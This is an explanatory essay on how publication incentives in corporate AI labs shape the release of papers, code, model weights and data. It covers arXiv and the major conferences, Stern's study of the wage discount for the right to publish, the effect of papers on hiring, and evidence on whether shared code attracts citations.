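# How Publication Incentives in Corporate AI Labs Shape the Release of Models, Code and Data

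## Papers, code, weights and data: what corporate AI labs can share

A corporate AI lab is a research group within a company whose staff may publish their work, much as university scientists do. Google DeepMind and Meta's FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) are the best-known examples. Publishing brings these researchers a reputation, citations and job offers. These incentives also affect people outside research, because a paper about an AI system often comes out with parts of the system, some of which allow outsiders to run or change it. But a company can also release only the paper. It is hard to tell how much the wish to publish leads companies to release the rest, since they also give models away for business reasons and withhold them for reasons of safety or secrecy.

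### What a lab can share

A lab can share roughly five things: the paper, the code, the training data, the model's weights, and access to a model that stays on the company's servers. Researchers call the code, data and trained models behind a paper its artifacts.

A paper describes a method and reports how well it worked. Other teams can then try to reproduce the work, with mixed success. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) cites an effort by the researcher Edward Raff to replicate results from 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who knew their work was sound may have been readier to help, but a gap that wide suggests that papers leave out much of what matters for replication. A company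 that publishes an idea can quickly lose exclusive use of it. Outside teams reproduced both AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and BERT, a Google language model, within months of their release, despite the amount of computing both needed.

Releasing code spares outsiders much of the guesswork. Training code shows how to produce a model, while inference code only runs a finished one. Meta released its Llama models with inference code alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts. Company code often depends on in-house software, which some industry researchers raised as an objection when the NeurIPS conference drew up its code policy. If a company deletes a public repository, other people still have their copies, and the permissions granted by Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, cannot be revoked.

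Training data lets outsiders see what a model learned from and check it for bias or private information. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that nobody can replicate a model without its entire original training data, even if the developer shares everything else. Companies withhold data over intellectual property, consent and privacy. They can only partly withdraw data they have already released. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them, but this rule binds only people who want to publish at NeurIPS and does not remove existing copies.

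The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are usually the most expensive thing to give away. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and whoever downloads the weights has the finished product. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one for which outsiders can run any input and read the full range of output probabilities. They can also train it further for a new task or remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down a copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can post it again. A company can fix a flaw for everybody at once when the model runs on its own servers, but with released weights it can only publish an update and hope people install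 it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes open from closed models by this loss of control. Licences do little to restore control because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes, developers often have limited means to enforce them. Some labs give the weights only to approved applicants, but Solaiman considers this unreliable too, because an approved user can pass the file on. Someone who has the weights without the training code and data has a working model but may know little about how the company made it.

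Hosted access lets outsiders send inputs to a model without getting a copy of it, through a chat page or through an API, an interface that lets other programs send the requests. The company can charge for this, watch for abuse and cut people off. Outsiders can still learn a little about the model itself. Researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, by testing them through the API. Keeping the model from outsiders makes hosted access safe for the company but hurts reproducibility, the ability of an independent team to obtain a paper's results from what its authors shared. The company may run several models and extra processing steps behind the page, and an outside researcher cannot tell which of them produced an answer. Once the company retires the model, nobody outside can repeat an experiment that used it.

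### How machine learning publishes

A machine learning paper usually appears first as a preprint, a version that no reviewer has yet approved, on the free server arXiv. The server records the posting date and keeps every version permanently. Its help page *Submission Version Availability* mentions settling who was first as one use of the record. An author who withdraws a paper adds a notice to it, but the earlier versions stay readable, so a company cannot remove a preprint it regrets.

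The authors then usually send the paper to a conference. In most sciences, journals carry the prestige, but in machine learning three yearly conferences do: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Reviewers judge the papers without seeing the authors' names. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.52%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei's *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and the next edition had more than 40,000 papers under review by November.

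Getting a paper accepted helps a researcher's career a good deal. The chairs of ICLR say one reason they review papers is to help institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. First authorship also matters because the first author is normally the person who did most of the work. An advertisement for research scientists at Meta lists first-authored papers at conferences such as ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR as a minimum qualification. Meta's *Research Scientist, Artificial Intelligence*, an advertisement for a post at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where the company builds its most advanced models, has the same requirement. Both advertisements accept a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so candidates don't need a doctorate.

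Acceptance at a top conference is a noisier signal than its weight in hiring would suggest. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, argue that growth in submissions has made acceptance less reliable. In their simulations, fitted to ICLR's public review scores, a paper that belongs in the top tenth had a one-in-eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one-in-four chance in 2027. They define quality as whatever reviewers' judgments have in common, so the model cannot show whether the reviewers are right. The study has no data on what employers do, but if the trend is real, they have more reason to look at other evidence, such as whether anybody uses a candidate's code or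 models.

Journals still matter for results that a company wants the wider world to notice, because few conference papers attract as much press attention. DeepMind published AlphaGo in *Nature* in 2016. According to a 2001 *Boston Globe* article reprinted on the history page of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), *Nature*, *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* had almost total control over which science reached the mainstream press.

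### Open publishing up to 2018

JMLR came out of a dispute over access. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded it in 2000 as a free online journal, and its first editors included people from AT&T, Microsoft and NEC. The field's main journal at the time was *Machine Learning*, for which the publisher Kluwer charged institutions $1,050 a year. In October 2001 forty members of that journal's editorial board resigned together, including Christopher Bishop and David Heckerman of Microsoft Research. In their letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated to the field in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they argued that authors received none of the journal's revenue and could at least expect the widest possible readership. The editor who stayed objected that JMLR had no track record, while tenure committees knew what a paper in the old journal meant. JMLR gained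 prestige anyway, ranking first in its category in the 2002 citation listings.

Making papers free to read did not lead researchers to release their code. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained that researchers rarely shared working versions of their algorithms. To give them an incentive, they proposed that a journal review software and publish a short article about it, which other researchers could cite. In *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, someone who had helped plan the scheme reasoned that resources follow academic recognition and citation. JMLR opened a software section on this model, an early and unusually frank use of publication credit to get artifacts released.

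Yann LeCun, one of the 2007 authors, was hired by Facebook in 2013 to lead its new lab, FAIR. Google had set up its own group, Google Brain, in 2011, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, which had started in London in 2010. All three labs published at academic conferences, and their staff helped to run them. The 2020 report by Pineau and colleagues on reproducibility at NeurIPS, for example, has authors from Facebook, Google, Yahoo and Apple. LeCun still held to the academic standard in 2024, when he told Elon Musk that research counts as science only if it is published in enough detail for others to check and repeat.

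The companies had their own reasons to allow all this. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) says the big technology companies built labs that imitate academic life, and cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. He also says that papers earn standing among scientists, while code earns standing among engineers and can make money for the company. A researcher who wants to share code and the manager who allows it may therefore have quite different reasons.

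The open-access campaign peaked in 2018, when researchers pledged not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Nature's publisher had announced. About 3,000 people had signed by 15 May, according to a *Science* report quoted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (2018). Synced's *ML Community Pledges to Boycott Nature's New Paywalled Journal* (2018) names research leads at Google, Facebook, Amazon and IBM among the supporters. The pledge, posted on an Oregon State University site, notes that virtually all the major machine learning venues charged nothing to read or publish papers.

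The signatories asked only for papers to be free to read, not for code, data or weights. The pledge covered only the new journal, so a person could sign it and still send a big result to *Nature*. A company that has already decided to publish a paper loses very little by letting everyone read it. Models were also open for a while. Solaiman, who charted prominent generative systems, found that open release was the norm until OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Her chart starts only in 2018, so the baseline is short.

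### From credit to release

A release can begin with a researcher who wants credit and writes a paper. The company then conducts a publication review, in which it can approve, refuse or delay the paper. The conference or journal asks for code, data and sometimes the model. The company may then hold a release review to consider whether outsiders should have the model, perhaps after running safety tests. It may end up releasing the full weights, releasing only the code, giving access to approved applicants, or sharing nothing beyond the paper.

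The ICLR 2027 timetable shows how a company can approve a paper months before it decides whether to release the code, weights or data. Papers were due on 16 September 2026. After that date nobody can delete a submission, and ICLR keeps it public, with the authors' names added, even if the authors withdraw it or the reviewers reject it. A company therefore has to approve the paper before knowing whether ICLR will accept it. Decisions follow on 9 December, and the call for final versions goes out in mid-February 2027. ICLR encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, so the company can spend those five months deciding whether to release anything else, or put off the decision indefinitely.

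Publishing a paper and releasing a model are separate decisions, and labs have often done one without the other. Google published a paper on its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind published one on its language model Gopher, but Solaiman classes both systems as fully closed. OpenAI did the reverse with ChatGPT in November 2022, opening it to the public with a web announcement but no paper. In research on models for satellite images, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that 39% of papers came with no weights. About half of those did come with code, but a reader who wants the model has to train it again. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) shows that developers can share everything, since this Swiss family of models has weights and training code released under Apache 2.0 and used only public datasets.

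Incentives link the decision to publish a paper with the decision to release code or a model. Meta's advertisement for research scientists lists both publishing and open-sourcing code as duties, so a researcher in that job has a reason to press for both. A release can also lead to a paper. Managers may decide to give a model away for commercial reasons, and the researchers then write it up and get the citations, although their wish for credit played no part in the decision. An outsider who sees only the paper and the download link can't tell which of these happened.

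## What researchers give up for the right to publish, and what firms gain

Employers can often fill a job for less pay if it has some other attraction. Economists call the pay that the worker gives up a compensating differential. The right to publish may work this way, because publishing builds a public reputation that a researcher can take to the next employer. A corporate lab that allows papers might therefore hire researchers for less, or hire better ones for the same money, which would give it a reason to allow publication regardless of what any particular paper contains. The best-known attempt to measure this discount used biologists in the late 1990s, whose salaries were far lower than those in AI today.

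### Biologists with several job offers

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, found that firms which let their scientists publish paid about 25% less than firms which did not. From June 1998 to June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent research jobs, finding them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website where biologists posted their CVs. In the working-paper version, 107 people reported 223 offers. Stern dropped offers for work outside research and everyone who had only one offer, which left 66 people with 166 offers. Of those offers, 123 included salary figures, which averaged about $62,000.

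Stern needed several offers per person because differences in ability can hide the discount. In a hypothetical example, a stronger biologist could earn $80,000 at a firm that forbids publishing or $60,000 at one that allows it, while a weaker biologist could earn $60,000 or $45,000. Both would give up a quarter of their pay to publish. If the firms that allow publishing mostly hire people like the stronger biologist, and the firms that forbid it mostly hire people like the weaker one, someone comparing salaries across firms would find a typical salary of $60,000 at both and wrongly conclude that scientists give up no pay to publish.

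In Stern's data, offers that allowed publishing paid about 3% more across the whole sample, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Stern compared each person's offers only with that person's other offers, those that allowed publishing paid about 24% less (a drop of 0.27 in the logarithm of salary). Large differences in ability had hidden this in the first comparison. A biologist at the 75th percentile of ability in the sample could expect nearly 40% more pay than the median biologist for a comparable job.

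The 25% figure is fragile, though. About 91% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on roughly ten offers that did not. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount fell to about 13% and was only marginally significant. Jobs that allowed publishing also tended to have other attractions. When Stern accounted for how strongly the firm encouraged publishing, the freedom to continue earlier projects and access to good equipment, the discount for permission alone was only about 6%, which was indistinguishable from zero, although these features together still went with lower pay. The 25% is probably closer to what scientists give up to work somewhere like a university than to what they give up for permission to publish alone.

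### Why publishing can push wages down or up

Stern considers two reasons for a firm to let its scientists publish. One is that scientists have a taste for science. They want credit for being first and will accept lower wages to get it. The other is what the economist Nathan Rosenberg called a "ticket of admission" to outside knowledge. A firm whose scientists publish, review papers and attend conferences hears about discoveries early and can judge which ones matter. This improves the firm's own research, and its scientists can bargain for part of the gain, which raises their wages.

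Stern's wage equation, slightly rearranged, is:

wage = γ × [β₀ + (φβ − α) × S]

Here γ is the scientist's ability, and β₀ is what each unit of ability is worth to any firm. S is 1 if the firm allows publishing and 0 if it does not. β is the extra value the firm gets from contact with outside science, φ is the share of that value the scientist wins in bargaining, and α is how much the scientist values publishing.

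Suppose a scientist's work is worth $80,000 a year to any firm. Contact with outside science adds $20,000, of which the scientist can win half, and the scientist would give up $30,000 a year to publish. A firm that allows papers then pays $80,000 plus $10,000 minus $30,000, or $60,000. It gets work worth $100,000, so it gains $40,000 before paying for conference trips and for staff to approve papers. A wage survey would show only the $20,000 difference between this salary and the $80,000 paid by a firm that doesn't allow papers, which understates both how much the scientist values publishing and how much the firm gains.

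In this model, stronger scientists get more prestige from publishing and better access to other people's work, so firms that expect to hire them benefit most from allowing papers. Ability and permission to publish therefore tend to go together, which makes a simple comparison of salaries misleading.

The savings for a firm can be large. Stern uses a wage discount of 20% and assumes that salaries make up two-thirds of research spending. A firm that encourages publishing can then employ nearly 15% more scientists of equal ability. Earlier studies of drug companies had found that such firms were about 40% more productive and attributed this to better science. Stern estimates that cheaper labour could account for around two-fifths of that advantage.

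The model leaves out what a firm loses when competitors read its papers. For an AI lab with a valuable method, that loss could easily outweigh any saving on salaries. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) examines this conflict between scientists who want to disclose their results and firms that may lose by it.

### Who would give up publishing for nothing

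An average discount can hide big differences between people. In *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann (2011) asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest wage they would accept for an industry research job, first under one publishing policy and then under another, with the rest of the job held constant. The difference between the two wages is the premium that a person wants for giving up publishing. Some wanted a large premium, some wanted none, and a few seemed to Roach and Sauermann to regard publishing as a burden.

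The premium depended partly on why people wanted to publish. Other things being equal, those who mainly saw papers as a way to get better jobs asked for less than those who wanted to advance scientific knowledge. This is probably because higher pay can replace a paper for someone who wants the paper in order to earn more later, but it does nothing for public knowledge. A discount from the career-minded group may not last, however, because someone who accepts low pay now to build a record may later use that record to demand a raise or leave.

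A larger survey suggests that many people headed for industry care little about publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give up publishing for free, so a secretive firm can hire them without paying extra. Some people in the sample would not give it up at virtually any price. Sauermann and Roach's earlier paper, *A taste for science?* (2010), reported that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary than those who preferred academia.

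But a firm that forbids publishing may have trouble hiring the best scientists. In the 2011 working paper that preceded their larger study, Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists wanted more pay to give up publishing and also expected higher pay whatever the firm's policy. They were no cheaper than other scientists even when allowed to publish, and forbidding it made them more expensive. This fits Stern's result, because a strong scientist can accept a pay cut to publish and still cost more than an average colleague. Letting researchers publish may therefore be less a way to save money than a requirement for getting top researchers to consider a company at all.

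People in these surveys said what they would accept, whereas Stern's biologists had real job offers. Survey respondents can easily say that no salary would make them stop publishing. But the surveys show how much people differ, which Stern's sample was too small to show well.

### Papers and recruitment in AI

AI companies have long treated publication as a recruiting tool. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), researchers said firms allowed papers partly to attract other researchers and partly to appear to be at the cutting edge. One industry researcher even received money for publishing, rather than accepting lower pay for the right to do so. Apple published almost nothing at the time. Researchers in universities and companies criticised it for this, and many took it as a sign that Apple's machine learning research was not very advanced.

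In December 2016, Apple changed its policy to let its researchers publish and engage with academics. Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had recently become Apple's director of AI research, announced the change at the NeurIPS conference while he was recruiting a team. Apple's first paper under the new policy, on making artificial training images more realistic, came out within weeks. The timing fits the recruiting explanation well, but Apple has not released figures that would show whether researchers became easier or cheaper to hire. The new policy covered papers and did not commit Apple to releasing code or models.

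Publishing lets other employers see which researchers are good. Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, matched the LinkedIn profiles of more than 40,000 people with computer science PhDs to their papers and patents. Among researchers outside the six companies Wu counted as top firms (Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple), those with a new paper but no related patent application were 27% more likely than similar coworkers without a paper to change employer within a year. They were also 51% more likely to join a top firm, an increase of only 1.8 percentage points because such moves are rare.

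Wu tested whether this public information mattered by using the delay in publishing patent applications, which usually stay secret for 18 months. About a quarter of the papers from industry had a matching application, which suggests a more valuable result. At first, researchers who wrote these papers moved less often than those whose papers had no matching application. Once the applications became public, these researchers were 35% more likely than the others to move to a top firm. Competitors seem to have missed some of the best people until they could see the evidence.

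Research that reveals a worker's talent helps the company put that person on the right projects, but competitors can also use it to decide whom to poach. This risk reduces what the employer gains from any wage discount. In Wu's model, less productive firms pay less and lose more people, so they give their staff less of the work that would reveal talent. A small AI company therefore has more reason than Google to worry about losing staff through publication, even though it may need papers more to attract researchers.

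*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) comes closer to showing that papers cause these moves. It followed about 18,000 people who first submitted to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2020. Because acceptance is partly luck, the study could compare researchers whose papers were accepted with those whose papers were rejected, giving more weight to rejected researchers whose review scores, backgrounds and job histories resembled those of the accepted group. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the same six top firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Unmeasured differences between the groups could still explain part of this.

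The effect was largest among students and postdocs, for whom acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm after three years by 9.4 percentage points, though the lasting gain went mainly to men. Women in this group were more likely to get tenure-track jobs instead. Companies seem to see ICLR as a good place to recruit, since they pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor it and often hold recruiting events there.

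Research internships let students get some of this benefit before they graduate. A student who spends a summer at a corporate lab usually has to leave the company's code and data behind, so a paper may be the only work from the internship that a future employer can see. The company gets to try out a possible recruit. Aidan Gomez, who later co-founded the AI company Cohere, was an intern at Google Brain when he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*. That 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The strong effect of an ICLR paper on students suggests that interns have good reason to push for publication, but Miserocchi and colleagues did not study interns separately.

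US immigration law gives some researchers another reason to publish. The O-1A, a temporary visa, and the EB-1A, a route to permanent residence, are both for people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business. Applicants without a major international award have to meet at least three criteria, from a list of eight for the O-1A and ten for the EB-1A. Both lists include writing scholarly articles, judging other people's work, which a researcher can do by reviewing for a conference, and making original contributions of major significance, which citations can help to prove. Neither list mentions code or trained models, although a widely used release could help to prove a major contribution.

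This could matter to many people. More than half of AI researchers in US industry between 2011 and 2021 were born abroad, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), though some already had citizenship or permanent residence. A high salary is also a criterion on both lists, so a well-paid researcher at a secretive lab can cite salary instead of articles. How often visas affect what AI researchers publish is unknown.

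### Whether the discount survives AI pay

Nobody appears to have repeated Stern's comparison using AI researchers, and the labour-market studies from 2026 measure something else. Repeating it would require finding researchers with offers from several labs, some that allow publishing and some that do not, and knowing the full value of each offer.

Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry earned 63% more and published about 65% fewer papers a year, while their patents rose more than sixfold. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined top firms published 46% fewer AI papers five years later, relative to those who took tenure-track jobs, but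 became relatively more likely to produce highly cited ones. Houssard found that company authors concentrate on fewer, more prestigious venues and take longer to publish. So even at companies that allow papers, researchers seem to publish less and more selectively.

The 63% may reflect more than payment for lost papers, since a researcher who moves to industry may also get more computing power, work on products that make money and lose the freedom to choose projects. The figure also comes from comparing companies with universities, whereas Stern's discount comes from comparing firms that allow publishing with firms that do not. Comparing average pay at open and secretive AI labs would not show whether researchers accept less pay in order to publish, because the labs may hire people of different ability. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that researchers who moved from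 academia to industry had the most papers and the highest citation averages, which suggests that companies were picking the strongest candidates. If open labs did the same, they could pay more on average even while each researcher accepted a discount.

The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars and excluding unexercised stock options. If researchers at the 2021 level gave up a quarter of their pay for the right to publish, they would forgo about $485,000 a year.

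Stern's equation suggests that the percentage discount should have shrunk. If pay rises because a lab hires abler people, the discount stays at 25%, since the value of publishing rises with ability too. But if the same ability becomes worth more to companies, β₀ rises and α need not. For example, if the work of the scientist valued earlier at $80,000 were now worth $800,000 and the other amounts stayed the same, a firm that allows papers would pay $780,000. The discount would still be $20,000, but that would be only 2.5% of the work's value. Akcigit and colleagues trace the rise in top AI pay to the advances in deep learning around 2012, which made existing skills much more valuable, so the second case looks closer to what happened.

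Researchers may accept a bigger discount than that for two reasons. Rich people can afford to give up more money for what they enjoy, and Stern allows for this effect. Higher pay at top firms also makes a paper more valuable to someone trying to join one. If acceptance at ICLR adds five percentage points to the chance of a job that pays $500,000 a year more, the paper is worth $25,000 a year on average. This matters most to students and to staff at lesser-known companies, because people already at top firms have less to gain from being noticed. Wu found that papers had their strongest effect on job moves among people outside those firms.

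Equity complicates the comparison further, because Stern recorded whether an offer included stock options but not what they were worth. The 25% is therefore a discount on salary alone, and at an AI company shares can be worth far more than salary. Shares also give researchers a reason to prefer secrecy, since a paper that helps a competitor might lower the value of the author's shares. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A percentage measured on biologists earning about $62,000 is almost no guide to how someone would weigh an offer like that against the right to publish.

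The 25% discount therefore probably does not apply to the best-paid AI researchers. The finding that some people, often the abler ones, are hard to hire without the right to publish may well still hold. Google DeepMind reportedly lost some researchers after it tightened its publication rules in 2025, which is consistent with that finding, though they may have left for other reasons. Even researchers who insist on publishing may not get a company to release much. Stern, and Sauermann and Roach, asked scientists about publishing their results, and a company can meet that demand with a paper while keeping the code, data and weights private.

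## What citations reward: papers, code and model weights

A paper alone can satisfy a researcher's wish to publish, but papers that come with code tend to attract more citations. Citations help with hiring, promotion and visas. If sharing code causes the extra citations, researchers have a selfish reason to press their employers to release more than the text. But much of the gap probably has other causes, and the best-known corporate labs are heavily cited even though they don't release the weights of their leading models.

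### How sharing leads to citations

Researchers who propose a new method usually have to show that it beats earlier ones. This is much easier when the earlier code is public, because they can run the old method on the same data instead of rebuilding it from the paper. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, a proposal for better checks on published results, mention colleagues who never compare their work with a paper that has no code. When a model costs a lot to train, researchers may need the weights too. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* treats public weights as the minimum condition for comparing or building on models of satellite images.

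However, a paper can attract comparisons without shared code, because later researchers can copy its results from a table. Raff (2022) found in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* that machine learning papers with more tables receive more citations, and suggested that this ease of comparison may be one reason.

Researchers also cite papers for the tools they provide. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, note that more than 30,000 research works cite the image datasets MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR. A small model can also attract citations as a tool. In 2020, researchers including some from the Brazilian start-up NeuralMind released BERTimbau, a version of Google's BERT for Brazilian Portuguese. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, counted 1,008 citations to the BERTimbau paper, compared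 with a median of two for papers at BRACIS, Brazil's main AI conference.

Hicsonmez and colleagues studied which earlier repositories (online folders of code) researchers acknowledged in their own, and found that the most popular fifth received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. Many of these popular repositories were for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other people adapt. Their developers had shared the weights but not always the training code or data.

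### Whether code causes the extra citations

In the largest recent comparison, Hicsonmez and colleagues examined about 55,000 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They used a language model to find each paper's code link and check what the repository contained. On average, papers with public code had more than twice as many citations as papers without it.

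A few highly cited papers can produce a large gap in average citations. Among BRACIS papers at least three years old, those with public code or data averaged 12.5 citations and the rest averaged 7.2, but the median was four in both groups. One paper, BERTimbau, accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the average for papers with code or data would fall to about 7.7. Papers with a free preprint did have a higher median than those without, ten citations against four, perhaps because the conference's proceedings are behind a paywall.

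The pattern looks more general at NeurIPS. Zhou and colleagues found that, each year from 2016 to 2021, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without. The most cited 1% of papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code. Papers with code also kept gaining citations for longer. Four years after publication, citation growth at the 75th percentile was still 79% for papers with code, but had slowed to under 20% for papers without. This could be because people keep using the code, or because the strongest papers tend to come with code.

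The main problem with all these comparisons is that papers with shared code may differ from other papers in ways that also affect citations. A rich team can pay someone to tidy its code, and it can also run bigger experiments and hire better-known people. Authors may also be more willing to share code for work they trust. Subject matters too, since a mathematical paper may have no code worth sharing and fewer potential readers. Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted for none of these differences when they compared citations, and they describe their result as a correlation.

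*The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) reviewed 500 papers from a medical imaging conference. Papers that used a public dataset, either an existing one or one the researchers released themselves, received 60.8% more citations a year than those that used only private data. The analysis could not account for the authors' reputations, which may explain some of the difference.

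Raff's study shows that results about citations can depend heavily on method. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) had concluded that findings in psychology, economics and social science receive more citations when other teams fail to replicate them. When Raff reanalysed the data, replication made no clear difference to Google Scholar citation counts, and papers that replicated had more citations in Semantic Scholar. Raff attributed the earlier result to pooling fields with very different citation habits, and built a model that treats each field separately and follows citations year by year.

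Raff then applied a version of this model to the 255 machine learning papers from the earlier replication attempt. Papers that Raff could reproduce received citations at a higher rate, and so did papers with public code. The model included both factors, so reproducibility alone did not explain the advantage of papers with code. But a reproducible paper can still be unimportant, and Raff had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest.

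Joshi and Croft (2026), in *Open Science in Astrophysics*, show that controls can reverse the raw result. They examined 53,194 astrophysics papers published between January 2021 and April 2025. The 337 papers that linked to code on GitHub had a median of three citations, compared with five for the others. But the papers with code were also newer, with an average age of 1.8 years compared with 2.4, so they had had less time to collect citations.

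Joshi and Croft therefore estimated an equation that included age. Leaving out some of the controls, it is:

log(1 + citations) = constant + 0.144 × code + 0.279 × data + 0.231 × open access + 0.374 × age in years + other controls

The variables for code, data and open access are each 1 if the authors shared that item and 0 if not. The other controls include the number of authors, the number of grants, the paper's length and its subfield. Because the equation uses logarithms, the coefficient of 0.144 for code means that papers with shared code had about 16% more citations than otherwise similar papers. Papers with shared data had 32% more. A paper that is 0.6 years younger is likely to have about 20% fewer citations, which alone would turn a 16% advantage into a small deficit.

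Because so few papers shared code, the 16% is uncertain, and anything from about 5% to 27% would fit the results. The controls are also incomplete. Papers with more grants were more likely to share code and data and also had more citations, but Joshi and Croft could measure only the number of grants, so a small travel award counted as much as a large NASA grant.

Almeida and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Goyal and others that instead matched similar papers and compared their citations after some of the authors had set up a GitHub repository. It estimated the gain at about 20%. A gain of 15 to 20% is a better guess at how much sharing code raises an ordinary paper's citations than the doubling in the raw averages. However, results from astrophysics may not carry over to machine learning, and neither method removes every difference between teams.

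### How much famous labs need to share

The best-known companies start with a large advantage in citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors were from OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

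| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Google DeepMind had more citations than the top four universities combined. OpenAI's average citation count is probably too low, because the data left out about 13,000 citations to its paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would raise the average to roughly 470.

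Topic explains only part of the citation gap between company and university papers. After Strauss and colleagues accounted for topic, a company paper still had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 1 to 2% or less for a university paper. Companies also publish more selectively, which raises their averages, while a university's total includes many minor papers by students.

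Strauss and colleagues did not record which papers came with code or weights, but the table suggests that a famous lab can be highly cited without releasing its best model. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading language models closed throughout the period and still averaged 278 and 131 citations per paper. Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, averaged 196. Each company had only about 60 papers, so one or two highly cited papers could change their order, and the figures can't show whether OpenAI would have had even more citations with open weights.

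A company can get citations for a model without releasing its weights. Other researchers can adopt the training method described in the paper, or test the model through an API and cite the company's report when they publish the results. API access therefore brings in some of the citations that the company might otherwise get by releasing weights.

Less famous companies can't count on this attention. Houssard studied more than 9,000 papers with public code in four areas of AI. Papers by company researchers alone received fewer citations over two years than papers by academics alone, and papers by mixed teams received the most. Since public code and a company affiliation were evidently not enough, a company like NeuralMind may need to offer something people can use before they notice its research.

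### Stars and downloads

Code and models also bring credit that doesn't depend on papers. GitHub displays how many users have starred a repository, to bookmark it or show approval, and how many have forked it, which means making their own copy to modify. Hugging Face displays download counts for models. These numbers are public and start to rise within days, whereas citations appear only after other people write papers.

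In Houssard's sample, GitHub repositories from company-only teams had more stars and forks than those from academic teams, and more often included documentation and examples. Among popular repositories, those with at least one company author on the paper had about 29 main contributors, compared with about 17 for purely academic ones. Only 4.7% of the company-only papers went from preprint to formal publication, compared with 23.2% of the academic ones, so stars may matter more to company researchers.

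Stars and citations usually go to the same projects. *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (2020) found a rank correlation above 0.7 between the two for papers from the same year, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhou and colleagues also found that they rise together at NeurIPS. A researcher who releases popular code may therefore get both, although a successful paper can also draw people to the code.

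But stars are easy to give. Hicsonmez and colleagues decided not to use them as a measure because some repositories have thousands of stars but contain only an introduction to a paper and no code. Downloads are hard to interpret too, since one automated program can fetch the same model many times. GitHub does help engineers by recording who changed each line of code. A future employer can look up what a particular person did, which is often impossible with the report on a large model.

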